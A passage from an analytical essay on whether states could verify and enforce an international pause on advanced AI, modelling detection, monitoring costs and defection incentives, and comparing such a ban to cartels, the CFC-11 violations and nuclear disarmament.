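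Nine watchers also produce more false alarms. If each has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest state, that state has almost a 9% chance of facing at least one accusation. The members could wait to act until two governments had independently found evidence. This would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 0.3%, but also cut the chance of catching a real programme from 37% to 7%.

Members may also leave the searching to each other, because every compliant state benefits when one of them finds a covert programme, whoever paid for the search. The calculation also assumes that the defector is not running the verification system. If it were, it might be able to hide its programme from the other members.

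### Finding the programme in time

In Gan's model, a finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, before the defector's lead can no longer be undone. Monitoring produces findings at random, at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence needs

m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.

The logarithm is 0.383 with his payoffs. If the window is 12 months, monitoring has to produce about 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring can deter even though this average wait is more than twice the window, because many findings come earlier than average and deterrence needs only a 32% chance of a finding within the window.

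The chance of detection needed to make defection unprofitable stays at 32% throughout the pause, but the time available to detect it shrinks. In Gan's main example, that time is how long the follower would take to catch up, which falls from 12 months to 5.74 months over the first two years. Monitoring then has to detect defection about twice as fast to give the same 32% chance.

Any delay in responding also reduces the time inspectors have to detect a defection. If the compliant country needs two months to confirm a finding, agree on a response and restart its programme, a 12-month window leaves inspectors ten months.

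These windows assume that the leader loses once the follower's AI passes the leader's frozen AI. If the leader had the nearly 46 months calculated earlier, and the ban lasted long enough for that to matter, deterrence would need about a quarter as many findings a month.

### What the parties would pay

Faster monitoring costs more. Neither country will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the ban (C − R), because it could refuse the agreement and race instead. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 times m, the number of findings a month, so each would pay for an m of at most 0.056.

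| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing gives each country a payoff of 1.0. By month 18, the ban's payoff is barely higher, and by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The spending needed to deter cheating reaches the most they will pay at month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months long. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the countries would no longer think the ban was worth the cost of monitoring.

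If monitoring costs half as much, the ban lasts until at least month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because his pause ends at month 36, and a programme started any later would not catch up before the leader restarts. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never agree to the ban. A one-month delay in responding brings the original date forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. So does computing power that doubles every three months instead of six.

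Gan chose the cost of 27 and the payoffs, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. But his example shows how an agreement could become too expensive to police even if both countries kept it and the visible gap between them did not change.

The window shrinks because computing power grows, so a limit on chips could prevent this. If the follower's computing power stayed fixed, the window would stay at 15 months, and the monitoring that the countries could afford at the start would still be enough years later. Members would then have to worry more about secret improvements in training methods, which would shorten the window even if the follower added no chips.

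Deterring a secret programme also takes less monitoring than preventing its success. Holding its chance of success to 10% would require monitoring to produce about six times as many findings as deterrence requires at the start of the pause. That would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the ban. Even if each country gave up the full 1.5 for monitoring, a programme that began on the first day would still succeed 51% of the time.

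### Similar countries, unequal gains

An agreement between near equals is harder to sustain. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could not start the ban at Gan's original cost, but they could at half that cost.

For two countries with the same capability and computing power, how long a ban can last depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If a defector needs to make as much progress as an open programme would in its first 12 months, the ban can last until month 12.4. If six months' worth of progress is enough, the countries cannot sustain a ban at any point.

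Unequal stakes usually shorten the ban too. If the leader would get 55% of control in a race, the follower gains less from complying and is more tempted to cheat, so the ban lasts until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9. At 60%, it lasts until month 2.9. The country that gains least from the ban sets the limit, because it needs the most deterring and is willing to give up the least for it. A leader that expected to win outright might not join. War on the Rocks raises this possibility even for an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs, since a leader confident of a lasting monopoly would not want to warn anyone.

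Gan finds the countries can extend the ban by agreeing to match each other's safety research. In his example, the research cuts the risk of catastrophe under the ban from 10% to 6.8%, and the ban can last until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. But he assumes the research makes only compliance safer, and a defector could also use what it had learned. If the research reduced a lone programme's risk by the same proportion, from 20% to 13.6%, his formulas would have the ban end at about month 15, earlier than without matching.

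### The price of being watched

Gan's monitoring cost covers resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the harm a country might suffer by revealing secrets, which the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider a main reason arms control is rare. According to War on the Rocks, a cluster of AI chips may serve researchers, commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Inspectors checking for a forbidden training run could therefore learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and where the weak points are.

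Better AI would help inspectors find secret programmes, but it would also help them infer more from the same records. A country has to consider both what a rival could infer today and what the rival's future AI might infer from stored data. In Gan's terms, the cost of each finding could rise even as the equipment got cheaper. If each country valued its lost secrets as much as the resources it spent on monitoring, the total cost would double, which in his example rules out the ban from the start.

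One way to limit this loss is to design checks that reveal only whether a country has complied. War on the Rocks suggests that the inspected country should also be able to confirm what the inspectors collected and kept. The article accepts that whether this could work against a determined government is still conjecture.

### The response has to be believable

Detection deters defection only if someone responds to it. Once a violation is found, the compliant country can restart its own programme and get R, or keep waiting and get S. If S is higher, it will wait, and the defector will get T even if monitoring is perfect.

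With Gan's payoffs, the country gains 0.4 by restarting, so its threat to restart is believable. It wouldn't be if a race were dangerous enough. With the risks from Gan's simulation of AI progress, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. The agreement can hold only between those two points.

Making the AI less dangerous doesn't necessarily make the agreement last longer. Gan also tries a case in which the leader's full-speed programme has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 75%. The threat to restart is then believable from the first day, but the countries have less reason to avoid a race, so they will pay less for monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

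Other responses would change the threshold. The next table replaces R with what each of them might leave the defector with.

| What happens after a timely discovery | Defector's payoff | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Others destroy the programme and impose further penalties | 0 | 22% |
| The other country restarts and the two race | 1.0 | 32% |
| Sanctions take 1.0 from the defector, but it finishes | 2.2 | 70% |
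| Sanctions take 0.5 from the defector, but it finishes | 2.7 | No chance is high enough |

In the last row, the defector is still better off than it would have been under the ban, so even certain detection would not deter it.

The threat of destroying a covert programme would be the best deterrent, if potential defectors believed it. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states should sabotage any rival's bid to dominate AI, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could carry it out without nuclear weapons. That objection concerns AI industries spread across two large countries, whereas a secret programme under a ban might occupy only a few sites, which would be easier to disable once found.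 But the attacker would also need to be sure that it had found the right sites. AI Frontiers describes a scenario in which a country stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and a rival government mistakes this for a race to superintelligence and sets off a conflict by attacking.

### Which agreement gives the first defector the least?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines agreements that rely on security devices attached to AI chips. The devices could let a country prove what its chips have done, or they could block forbidden uses altogether. The paper compares how much advantage the first country to defect would gain under each arrangement.

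They model two blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth zero. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, neither bloc gains by defecting if the first defector would win less than 74% of the time. That chance depends largely on how quickly the other side finds out. If a defector always wins when it isn't caught in time and wins half the time when it is, the other side must catch it in time in at least 52% of cases to keep its chance of winning below 74%.

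This is more than Gan's 32%, mainly because a defector that has to race loses less in Aarne and Petrie's example than in his. The required detection also depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning were worth 2, it would be 89%. Above about 2.2, no detection would be enough, because an evenly matched race would be worth more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 reasonable, but note that a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put the figure between 2 and 10, depending on how much it could capture. They also expect defection to be somewhat more tempting than in their model, because most states would prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI.

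They conclude that agreements that only require chip use to be reported would probably be more stable than agreements that require chips to block forbidden uses. If one side cheats on a reporting agreement, the other can switch its own chips to forbidden work as soon as it finds out. If the chips block forbidden uses, a country that secretly learns to unlock its own could gain a long lead while its rival's remain locked. The hardwired pause described earlier would leave compliant countries in a similar position, since they would have given up the chips they needed to respond.

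Blocking the forbidden work would become safer than reporting it if a very short breach could be decisive, because a country might win before anyone could respond. Aarne and Petrie thought in April 2025 that this was not very plausible, because with nearly real-time checks the defector would have to finish within perhaps a few hours. That reasoning applies to chips that inspectors know about. A hidden cluster would send no reports, so other countries might not find it for months.

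Reporting agreements also leave large numbers of unrestricted chips in place. If such an agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately put them to forbidden uses, and the race might be faster and more dangerous than one that had never stopped. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this danger could help keep the agreement stable. But it might also make a compliant government reluctant to announce that it had caught somebody cheating.

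### When AGI seems close

Before countries can check on each other, each has to know what its own companies are doing. In the first stage of the two-stage model that Sytsma and Moon built at RAND, each country therefore decides how much oversight of its AI industry to add beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. In the second stage, the countries interact repeatedly until AGI arrives, and in each period they can comply, race openly or defect in secret.

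A government that cannot monitor its own industry cannot prove its compliance, even if it wants to. If it expects its rival to remain opaque, it may decide that opening up is pointless, and both can get stuck without verification even though they would prefer restraint. The country that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether an agreement is possible. Sytsma and Moon therefore suggest that states consider helping a rival build its oversight through technical assistance or shared monitoring platforms.

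They find that verification deters cheating less as AGI appears imminent, because there is less time left to punish a defector. Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain of 2, inspectors immediately catch half of all defectors, and a defector who is caught loses 0.5 for each month left before AGI. The expected penalty is then 0.25 for each remaining month, so it deters cheating only if AGI is more than eight months away. Even if inspectors caught every defector immediately, the penalty would not deter cheating in the last four months.

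The deterrent depends on when governments think AGI will arrive, so a false rumour of a breakthrough could weaken it as much as a real breakthrough. A ban that reliably postponed AGI would strengthen the deterrent, because a defector would face a longer period of punishment. But a secret programme might bring AGI closer and so shorten the period in which others could punish the defector.

For this last stretch, Sytsma and Moon recommend measures that make a country's position after AGI depend on how it behaved before. They want governments to develop these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still support them. Governments could, for example, promise to share the benefits of AGI only with countries that had kept the agreement. This promise could deter a government that expected its rivals to remain strong enough to withhold something it wanted. It would do much less to deter one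 that expected a decisive lead, because that government would not expect to need a share of its rivals' benefits.

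## How far does a ban resemble a cartel?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to sell less, or charge more, than they would if they competed. Its members face much the same problem as states under a ban. The firms raise the price by holding output down, and the high price makes it profitable for one of them to sell extra in secret.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price in dollars is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. If both keep to a quota of 30 units, the price is $60 and each earns $1,800 (C). If both sell 40, the price is $40 and each earns $1,600 (R). If only one sells 40, the price is $50, so the cheating firm earns $2,000 (T) and the other earns $1,500 (S). A firm gains $200 by cheating if its rival complies, but only $100 if its rival cheats too. Either way, selling ten extra units lowers the price of its other 30 by $10 each, but the extra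 units sell for $50 each if the rival complies and $40 if it cheats.

In this cartel, a rival's compliance doubles a firm's net incentive to defect. The firms' outputs are strategic substitutes, but AI programmes may or may not be.

### How patience holds a cartel together

If the two firms competed only once, both would cheat. Cartels can last because their members compete repeatedly, so a firm that cheats today may lose its share of later profits.

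In the standard model, n equal firms share a profit of 1 in each period, and each earns 1/n by obeying the agreement. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market and earns 1 for one period. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything from then on. How much this matters to the cheat depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of receiving 1 a period from now. Obeying for ever is worth

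(1/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1 / (n(1 − δ)),

and cheating is worth 1, so a firm obeys if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, and ten firms need at least 0.9. As Levenstein and Suslow (2006) explain in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, adding a firm doesn't change how much a cheating firm can take, but it leaves each honest member with a smaller share. The same thing happened when Gan's game grew from two countries to ten.

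A "period" here is the time the others take to discover the cheating and respond. If that takes k years and δ is the discount factor for one year, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. At a yearly discount factor of 0.9, two firms could keep their agreement even if cheating went unnoticed for six and a half years, while ten firms would have to discover it within one year.

Firms that care less about the future seem to make worse cartel partners. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that changes in firms' own discount rates significantly affected how long cartels lasted, although market interest rates did not. The equivalent under a ban might be a government that expects to lose power soon and so cares little about what other states will do to its country in ten years.

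### Secret price cuts

The standard model assumes that everyone learns about the cheating after one period. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, asked how the other firms would find out. A firm that can secretly break the agreement earns more than one that keeps it, so he thought every cartel had to enforce its agreement, mainly by detecting price cuts.

If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount, a cartel member that offers discounts to 100 customers has a 63% chance of being exposed, and one that offers them to 1,000 is almost certain to be. Stigler therefore predicted that cartel members would secretly cut prices for a few large buyers and keep them up for small ones. A secret AI programme with 100 employees, each with a 1% chance of revealing it, would run the same 63% risk, which is a reason to keep the staff small.

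A firm that cheats on a cartel has to win customers to profit, and its rivals notice when they lose them. Stigler considered this the basic way to detect a price-cutter. By contrast, a state that secretly trains a better AI takes nothing from anyone until it uses the AI, and by then the other states may have no time left to respond.

Stigler also worked out how much business a firm could take before its rivals should suspect it of cheating. In an industry with 100 buyers, 95% of whom normally stay with the same seller, a cheat can take from each rival about 4% of an average firm's sales. That figure hardly changes with the number of rivals, so the total grows with each additional rival. A cheat with four rivals can increase its sales by about 17%, and one with 19 rivals by more than 80%. A larger cartel makes secret cheating more rewarding here because the cheat can take a little from each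 of more rivals without any of them noticing.

A cartel that cannot detect cheating well can set its price only a little above the competitive level, so that members gain less from undercutting it. Similarly, a ban with weak inspections could permit more capable AI, so that members have less reason to cheat. This could easily backfire, though, because a state that did cheat would start closer to the AI that the ban is meant to prevent.

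### Punishing without proof

Firms often can't tell whether they are losing sales because a rival has cut its price or because customers are buying less. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself under this uncertainty. When the price falls unexpectedly far, all the firms start a price war, then later return to the agreement. The threat of a price war stops them from cheating. But weak demand sometimes causes the price to fall that far, and the firms must start a price war then too, because otherwise a firm could cheat and blame weak demand.

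Such a cartel has price wars even if nobody cheats. If demand has a 5% chance each month of falling far enough to trigger a price war, the chance of at least one within a year is 46%. Firms can tolerate this because they lose some profit and then resume colluding. If states enforced a ban in the same way, they would restart their AI programmes whenever the evidence suggested cheating and stop again later. A race in Gan's game has a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe, so a ban could not survive many false alarms.

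Cheating also becomes more tempting when there is more to win at once. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986), demand rises and falls, and firms are often most tempted to cheat when it is high, because they profit from the boom immediately but are punished later, when demand may be back to normal. Suppose the profit in the n-firm model doubles to 2 for one period and then returns to 1. Two firms now need a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.5, and ten need 0.95 instead of 0.9. Two firms with a discount factor of 0.6 would have to lower the boom price until their combined profit was 1.5 for neither to gain by cheating.

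For a ban, the equivalent of a boom would be a discovery that suddenly made prohibited AI easier or more valuable to build. A cartel survives a boom by demanding less restraint from its members. A ban that did the same would relax its limits just after a breakthrough, when the danger might be greatest. Keeping the limits would require better inspections or heavier penalties at short notice.

The evidence for price wars in booms is thin. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames* examined American manufacturing and found little sign of them in booms or recessions. Prices in industries with high profit margins did tend to move against the business cycle, however, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts. Later theorists pointed out that booms often last. If high demand today means high demand tomorrow, a firm that cheats has more to lose, and the temptation is greatest when profits are about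 to decline. A government that expected a ban to collapse soon anyway would face a similar temptation.

### How long cartels last, and why they end

Stigler's argument led many economists to expect that cartels would quickly collapse. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey found that many did, often in less than a year, but that many others lasted between five and ten years and some for decades. Average duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the large samples it compared.

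They also looked at 19 industries that researchers had studied in detail, which included about 50 separate cartels. New competitors broke up just over a third of these cartels, and disputes over how to share the gains or adjust the agreement ended about a quarter. War ended 15% and legal action a little over 10%. Cheating ended only three of the cartels. In the larger samples, internal conflict accounts for between 24% and 59% of breakdowns, but that category combines cheating with open disagreement.

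The figures suggest that members can often keep cheating under control, which is some comfort for supporters of a ban. They also suggest that states outside the ban, and disputes among members about who gives up what, could be greater threats than secret programmes. But the figures only count cheating that destroyed a cartel, and some cartels survived it. American sugar refiners broke their rules fairly often in the 1920s and 1930s, and the others usually ignored the violation or matched it. Members of a ban may not be able to tolerate occasional cheating as a cartel can, because even one secret programme could be enough to defeat the ban.

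The sample of cartels is also not random, because researchers study the ones that prosecutors caught or that left good records. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most published estimates put the share of cartels uncovered at between 10% and 33%. The best-hidden cartels may have lasted longer than the rest or failed before anyone noticed them.

Successful cartels rely less on price wars than the theory suggests. Levenstein and Suslow found that they preferred to invest in monitoring each other. In seven of the 19 industries, a joint sales agency sold every member's output, so no member could cut its own price. Most of these seven cartels were among the more successful. The closest equivalent under a ban is to keep AI chips in supervised facilities, as the MIRI draft requires. If a company in the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s sold more than its quota, the next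 year it had to buy from a member that had sold less. It is hard to see how a state could give back a lead in AI in a similar way. It could share its results with the other states, but that would give all of them the AI they had agreed not to build.

In their 2011 study, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up. "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," they concluded. This may be partly because weak cartels have more cheating to punish. Even so, the finding gives some reason to doubt that occasional punishment would keep a ban stable.

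The threat of punishment can matter greatly to a cartel even if it rarely punishes anyone. Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain markets to German bromine producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from retaliating, Dow began selling in those markets. States that had given up the means to restart their AI programmes would likewise be unable to retaliate in kind, and a potential defector would know it.

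### The enforcer's spare capacity

A cartel member needs spare capacity to punish a cheat by flooding the market. In OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, Saudi Arabia has been the main example. Levenstein and Suslow cite work on its role as a swing producer, which adjusts its own output to support the price, and as a potential enforcer. The two roles go together because a country that pumps less than it could has spare oil to punish others with, though it could also sell that oil for its own benefit.

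An invented example shows how spare oil capacity can be used both to cheat on a cartel and to punish cheating. Suppose a group of exporters sells 30 million barrels a day at $80, and each extra million barrels lowers the price by $7. One member, the enforcer, sells 10 million barrels and could sell 2 million more. A smaller member that normally sells 3 million secretly adds half a million, which earns it about $28 million more a day. If the enforcer then used all its spare capacity, the price would fall by a further $14. That would cost the smaller member far more than it had gained from cheating, and the enforcer relatively little.

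If the enforcer itself cheated by adding half a million barrels while everyone else complied, it would gain only about $3 million a day. That is a small fraction of what the smaller member gained from the same amount of oil, because the lower price would also apply to the 10 million barrels the enforcer was already selling. Its large market share therefore gives it a reason to keep the price up, which is useful because the other members may have no other way to restrain it. Levenstein and Suslow note that a large firm can be difficult to discipline if the rest of the industry is small.

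A state that kept AI chips to enforce a ban would have the same two uses for them, but it might lack a cartel enforcer's reason for restraint. Extra oil lowers the price of the oil a country already sells, but a secret lead in AI would not devalue the rest of a country's power and might well increase it.

Levenstein and Suslow left OPEC out of their survey because governments also want economic stability and international influence, which simple models of profit don't capture. Governments under a ban also have aims besides profit, so the figures on private cartels are at best a rough guide to how states would behave.

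### CFC-11, a ban that firms broke

The prohibition of CFC-11 is in some ways a better comparison than a cartel. Manufacturers used this gas to make insulating foam, among other things, until it turned out to damage the ozone layer. A treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required production to end worldwide by 2010, and countries' reports indicated that it had. Old foam and cooling equipment kept leaking the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall faster and faster.

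By 2013 it was falling more slowly. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had risen and that somebody was probably making the gas again. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan had detected plumes of polluted air, and researchers used wind data to trace much of the increase to the Chinese provinces of Shandong and Hebei. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, gives these average emissions in thousands of tonnes a year.

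| | Worldwide | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 | 7.2 |
| 2014–2017 | 70 | 15 |
| 2019 | 52 | 5 |

Eastern China accounted for 40 to 60% of the increase, according to UNEP's *Annex II*, a summary of findings by the treaty's scientific and technical panels. NOAA attributes about 60% of the later fall to the same region, give or take 30 percentage points. Nobody has located the other sources, because the monitoring network has gaps.

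The reward for cheating was small. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning organisation, found 18 companies in ten provinces that used CFC-11 to make foam. Several told its investigators that CFC-11 made better foam and was cheaper, typically by about $150 a tonne, according to PlasticsToday's *Surge in atmospheric CFC-11 levels points to illegal Chinese use*. UNEP estimates that it would take production of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year to explain the emissions. At $150 a tonne, the buyers would have saved between $6 million and $10.5 million a year in total. The firms were hiding from inspectors, and one factory kept a stock of HCFC-141b, the legal alternative, "just for show". A state that keeps its own promise can still have violations on its territory if it doesn't control its companies.

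Compliance had probably raised this reward, though the best evidence concerns a later stage of the treaty. Countries had begun to phase out HCFC-141b as well, so its supply fell and its price rose. UNEP lists both changes among the factors that could have led foam makers back to CFC-11. Global Insulation reports an Environmental Investigation Agency estimate that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched after the supply fell. The original ban may have helped illegal producers too. With no legal CFC-11 on the market, they only had to undercut the substitute. But none of these sources measures that effect, and UNEP also mentions spare capacity at chemical plants and growing demand for insulation.

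Many firms broke the ban on CFC-11, and one seller estimated that it made up 70% of the blowing agent used in China. Competition among these firms would have pushed the price down and passed much of the gain from cheating on to buyers. A defector from an AI ban might likewise be one of several.

China reported that it had destroyed two illegal plants, seized 29.9 tonnes of the gas and investigated 1,172 companies (Battesti, 2019). The seizure was less than a thousandth of the lowest estimate of a year's production, but emissions still fell sharply in 2019. Exposure may not fully explain the fall. NOAA dates the drop in eastern China's production to 2017 and 2018, so it may have begun before the scientists published.

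The CFC-11 case is mixed evidence about detection. Scientists took about five years to report the violation, even though CFC-11 escapes into air that other countries can sample and a training run does not. NOAA thinks the world still avoided a substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer. The damage grew with the amount of gas released, so stopping late was worthwhile. In Gan's main example, the other states would have at most a year to find a secret AI programme.

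### Where the comparison fails

Cartels harm outsiders, mainly their customers, who pay more and therefore want the members to cheat. Stigler describes buyers who invent lower offers from a rival to get a discount. Courts in many countries won't enforce a cartel's agreement, and prosecutors try to break it up. A ban is meant to protect outsiders from a danger, so people who fear the AI have a reason to report a cheat. The members can also write their agreement down, send inspectors openly and offer rewards to informers. This should make a ban easier to police than a cartel with the same temptation to cheat. But a ban would have opponents too, since it also keeps a product from people who want it. Someone who expected advanced AI to cure diseases might see the members as a cartel and think a secret laboratory was helping the public.

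A more serious difference is that cheating on an AI ban may be harder to punish. A firm that cheats on a cartel gains a little for a while and then faces its rivals again, so they can punish it. A defector from an AI ban could gain a decisive lead before its rivals have a chance to respond, and they may be unable to punish it afterward.

The n-firm model can include this possibility. Suppose that a state which cheats for one period has a chance w of gaining a decisive lead, after which it keeps the whole prize for ever. Otherwise the others catch it, and it gets nothing from then on. Cheating is now worth 1 + wδ/(1 − δ), so a state complies only if

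δ(1 − w) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If w is zero, this is the ordinary cartel condition, and a patient enough state will always comply. If w is larger than 1/n, no amount of patience will make a state comply, because a patient state also puts more value on a permanent victory. Two equal states could keep the agreement only if a secret programme had less than a 50% chance of success. With ten states, the chance would have to be below 10%, so the others would need to stop more than nine in ten secret programmes.

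## How does a ban differ from an arms race, and what did earlier weapons bans show?

Unlike a cartel's members, who compete for money, states that arm against each other compete for security, and each loses much of what it gains when the other arms too. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum still favoured building, because a Russian railway alone would leave Britain much worse off. It did not mention that both countries could save money by not building.

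Suppose a railway costs c, having the only one is worth a, and facing a rival that has the only one does damage b. If a country's payoff with no railways is zero, then C = 0, T = a − c, R = −c and S = −b. A country gains a − c by building if its rival holds back and b − c if its rival builds. The rival's restraint therefore raises the incentive to build only if a is larger than b, meaning that being ahead helps more than being behind hurts. The memorandum describes a case where b is larger. If, for example, a is 3, b is 5 and c is 2, Britain would gain 1 by building if Russia held back and 3 if Russia built.

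In an open arms race, each side expects the other to build, so its decision depends on b, while a covert defector expects the other side to hold back and decides based on a. If military advantage is purely relative, so that one side's gain is the other's loss, then a equals b for two equal countries, and a rival's compliance doesn't change the incentive to build. Compliance still raises the payoff from building, from −c to a − c.

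Jervis uses the term "security dilemma" for the wider problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, the British and German fleets each threatened the other country, whatever either government intended. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, and its Foreign Secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. But the Germans knew that the British navy could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel.

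States can worry less about cheating if they can withstand it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to see whether a disturbance on the Continent was serious, because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours and might be in grave danger before an aggressor's intentions were clear, so it interfered early and often. Jervis finds the same disagreement about safety margins in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, where opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead and supporters thought it could not.

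Large arsenals provide a margin of safety against cheating. A country with a thousand warheads can tolerate a rival that has secretly built another twenty, but a country with none may not be able to. Disarmament can therefore make each remaining violation more dangerous while making war less destructive.

### Why hidden weapons matter more near zero

In *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, asked how far the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their missiles if each might be hiding some. The better the inspection, he wrote, the smaller the force each side needs to deter an attack. An agreement that left both sides with large missile forces could tolerate some doubt about a small secret one, but an agreement that outlawed missiles would need much more assurance that neither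 side was hiding any. This relation between disarmament and the inspection it requires later became known as the Wiesner curve.

In Wiesner's example, if each side kept 200 missiles in concrete shelters, an attacker would need 1,000 missiles with a median accuracy of one mile to have a 90% chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. He thought inspectors could easily detect a build-up of that size.

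A simpler calculation shows how the requirement changes as the permitted forces shrink. Suppose each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the attacker fires the same number at every target. It wants to leave fewer than one survivor on average, so if the other side has N missiles, it must fire k at each, where

N × 0.5ᵏ < 1.

| Missiles each side may keep | Missiles the attacker needs | Missiles it must have hidden |
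|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 700 | 600 |
| 50 | 300 | 250 |
| 20 | 100 | 80 |
| 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Wiesner reported an estimate that physical evidence of past production would leave inspectors unsure about 50 to 500 large nuclear weapons. In this example, if inspectors might have missed 500 weapons, and the side hiding them had missiles to carry them, both sides could safely go down to 100 missiles each but not to 50. If inspectors might have missed only 50, both sides could go down to 20 but not to ten. If both sides went down to zero, even one missed weapon would make the reduction unsafe. Wiesner therefore wanted both countries to keep a small nuclear force until they had considerable confidence in the inspectors.

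Small violations are also harder to find. Wiesner pointed out that inspectors need to find only one hidden missile to expose a cheat. If they have a 5% chance of finding any particular missile, they are 99% likely to find at least one of 100, but only 14% likely to find one of three. As the permitted forces shrink, fewer hidden missiles are enough to be dangerous, so inspectors are more likely to miss a dangerous violation.

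A common way to build trust is less useful for a ban. Jervis suggests dividing a large agreement into many small exchanges, so that each side can check on the other before going further and loses little if the other cheats. Two countries could cut their forces this way from 200 missiles to 100, and then to 50. Going from a few missiles to none is riskier, because a country that does so honestly while its rival cheats may lose everything.

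How closely an AI ban resembles nuclear zero depends on what it leaves in place. If nobody has the forbidden AI and a single programme could win a decisive lead, the ban belongs in the bottom row of the table. Plan A would leave both countries with AI as good as top human experts. That AI might serve the same purpose as Wiesner's small deterrent force if it could help defend against slightly better AI. If slightly better AI could overwhelm it, both countries would be nearly as exposed as if they had kept nothing.

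Wiesner thought that deeper disarmament would be easier to inspect in some ways. A system that warns of surprise attack has to watch many places continuously and report at once, because missiles arrive quickly, but inspectors of a disarmament agreement would usually have days, weeks or months. He also expected countries to open up as they disarmed, because they would have no military secrets left to protect. That expectation does not apply well to AI, because a country under a ban would still have commercial secrets in its data centres, and its armed forces would still be using existing AI.

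Later work on a nuclear ban no longer required certainty. *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (2010) proposes that inspectors be able to detect militarily significant violations, with high confidence, in time for other countries to protect themselves. This is much the same as finding a secret AI programme while there is still time to respond. But the standard becomes stricter as a ban succeeds, because a violation that would have made no difference among large arsenals can be significant when no other country has nuclear weapons.

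### Schelling's nervous world

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that abolishing nuclear weapons could make a crisis more dangerous. He complained that the new supporters of abolition had hardly studied the role of deterrence in total disarmament and had not explained what would happen if a major war broke out. He noted that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939 either, and that one country invented, built and used them before World War II ended.

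Schelling thought a country "has" the bomb to the extent that it can build one quickly. The United States took about five years to make its first two weapons, but he guessed that India, which already has some, might need a few weeks or less to make more. Every former nuclear power would still have the knowledge, the experts and probably some of the material. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only the fear of a whistle-blower could cast doubt on a plan to hide it. He expected a responsible government to make sure it had some available in a crisis, and to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

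If war seemed likely, the disarmed countries would all hurry to rearm. The first to succeed might use its weapons to destroy the others' laboratories and stores. It might threaten a nuclear attack unless they stopped work and let its inspectors in, or strike at a rival's leaders and demand surrender. Schelling concluded that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt", and added that each government would think it was acting in self-defence.

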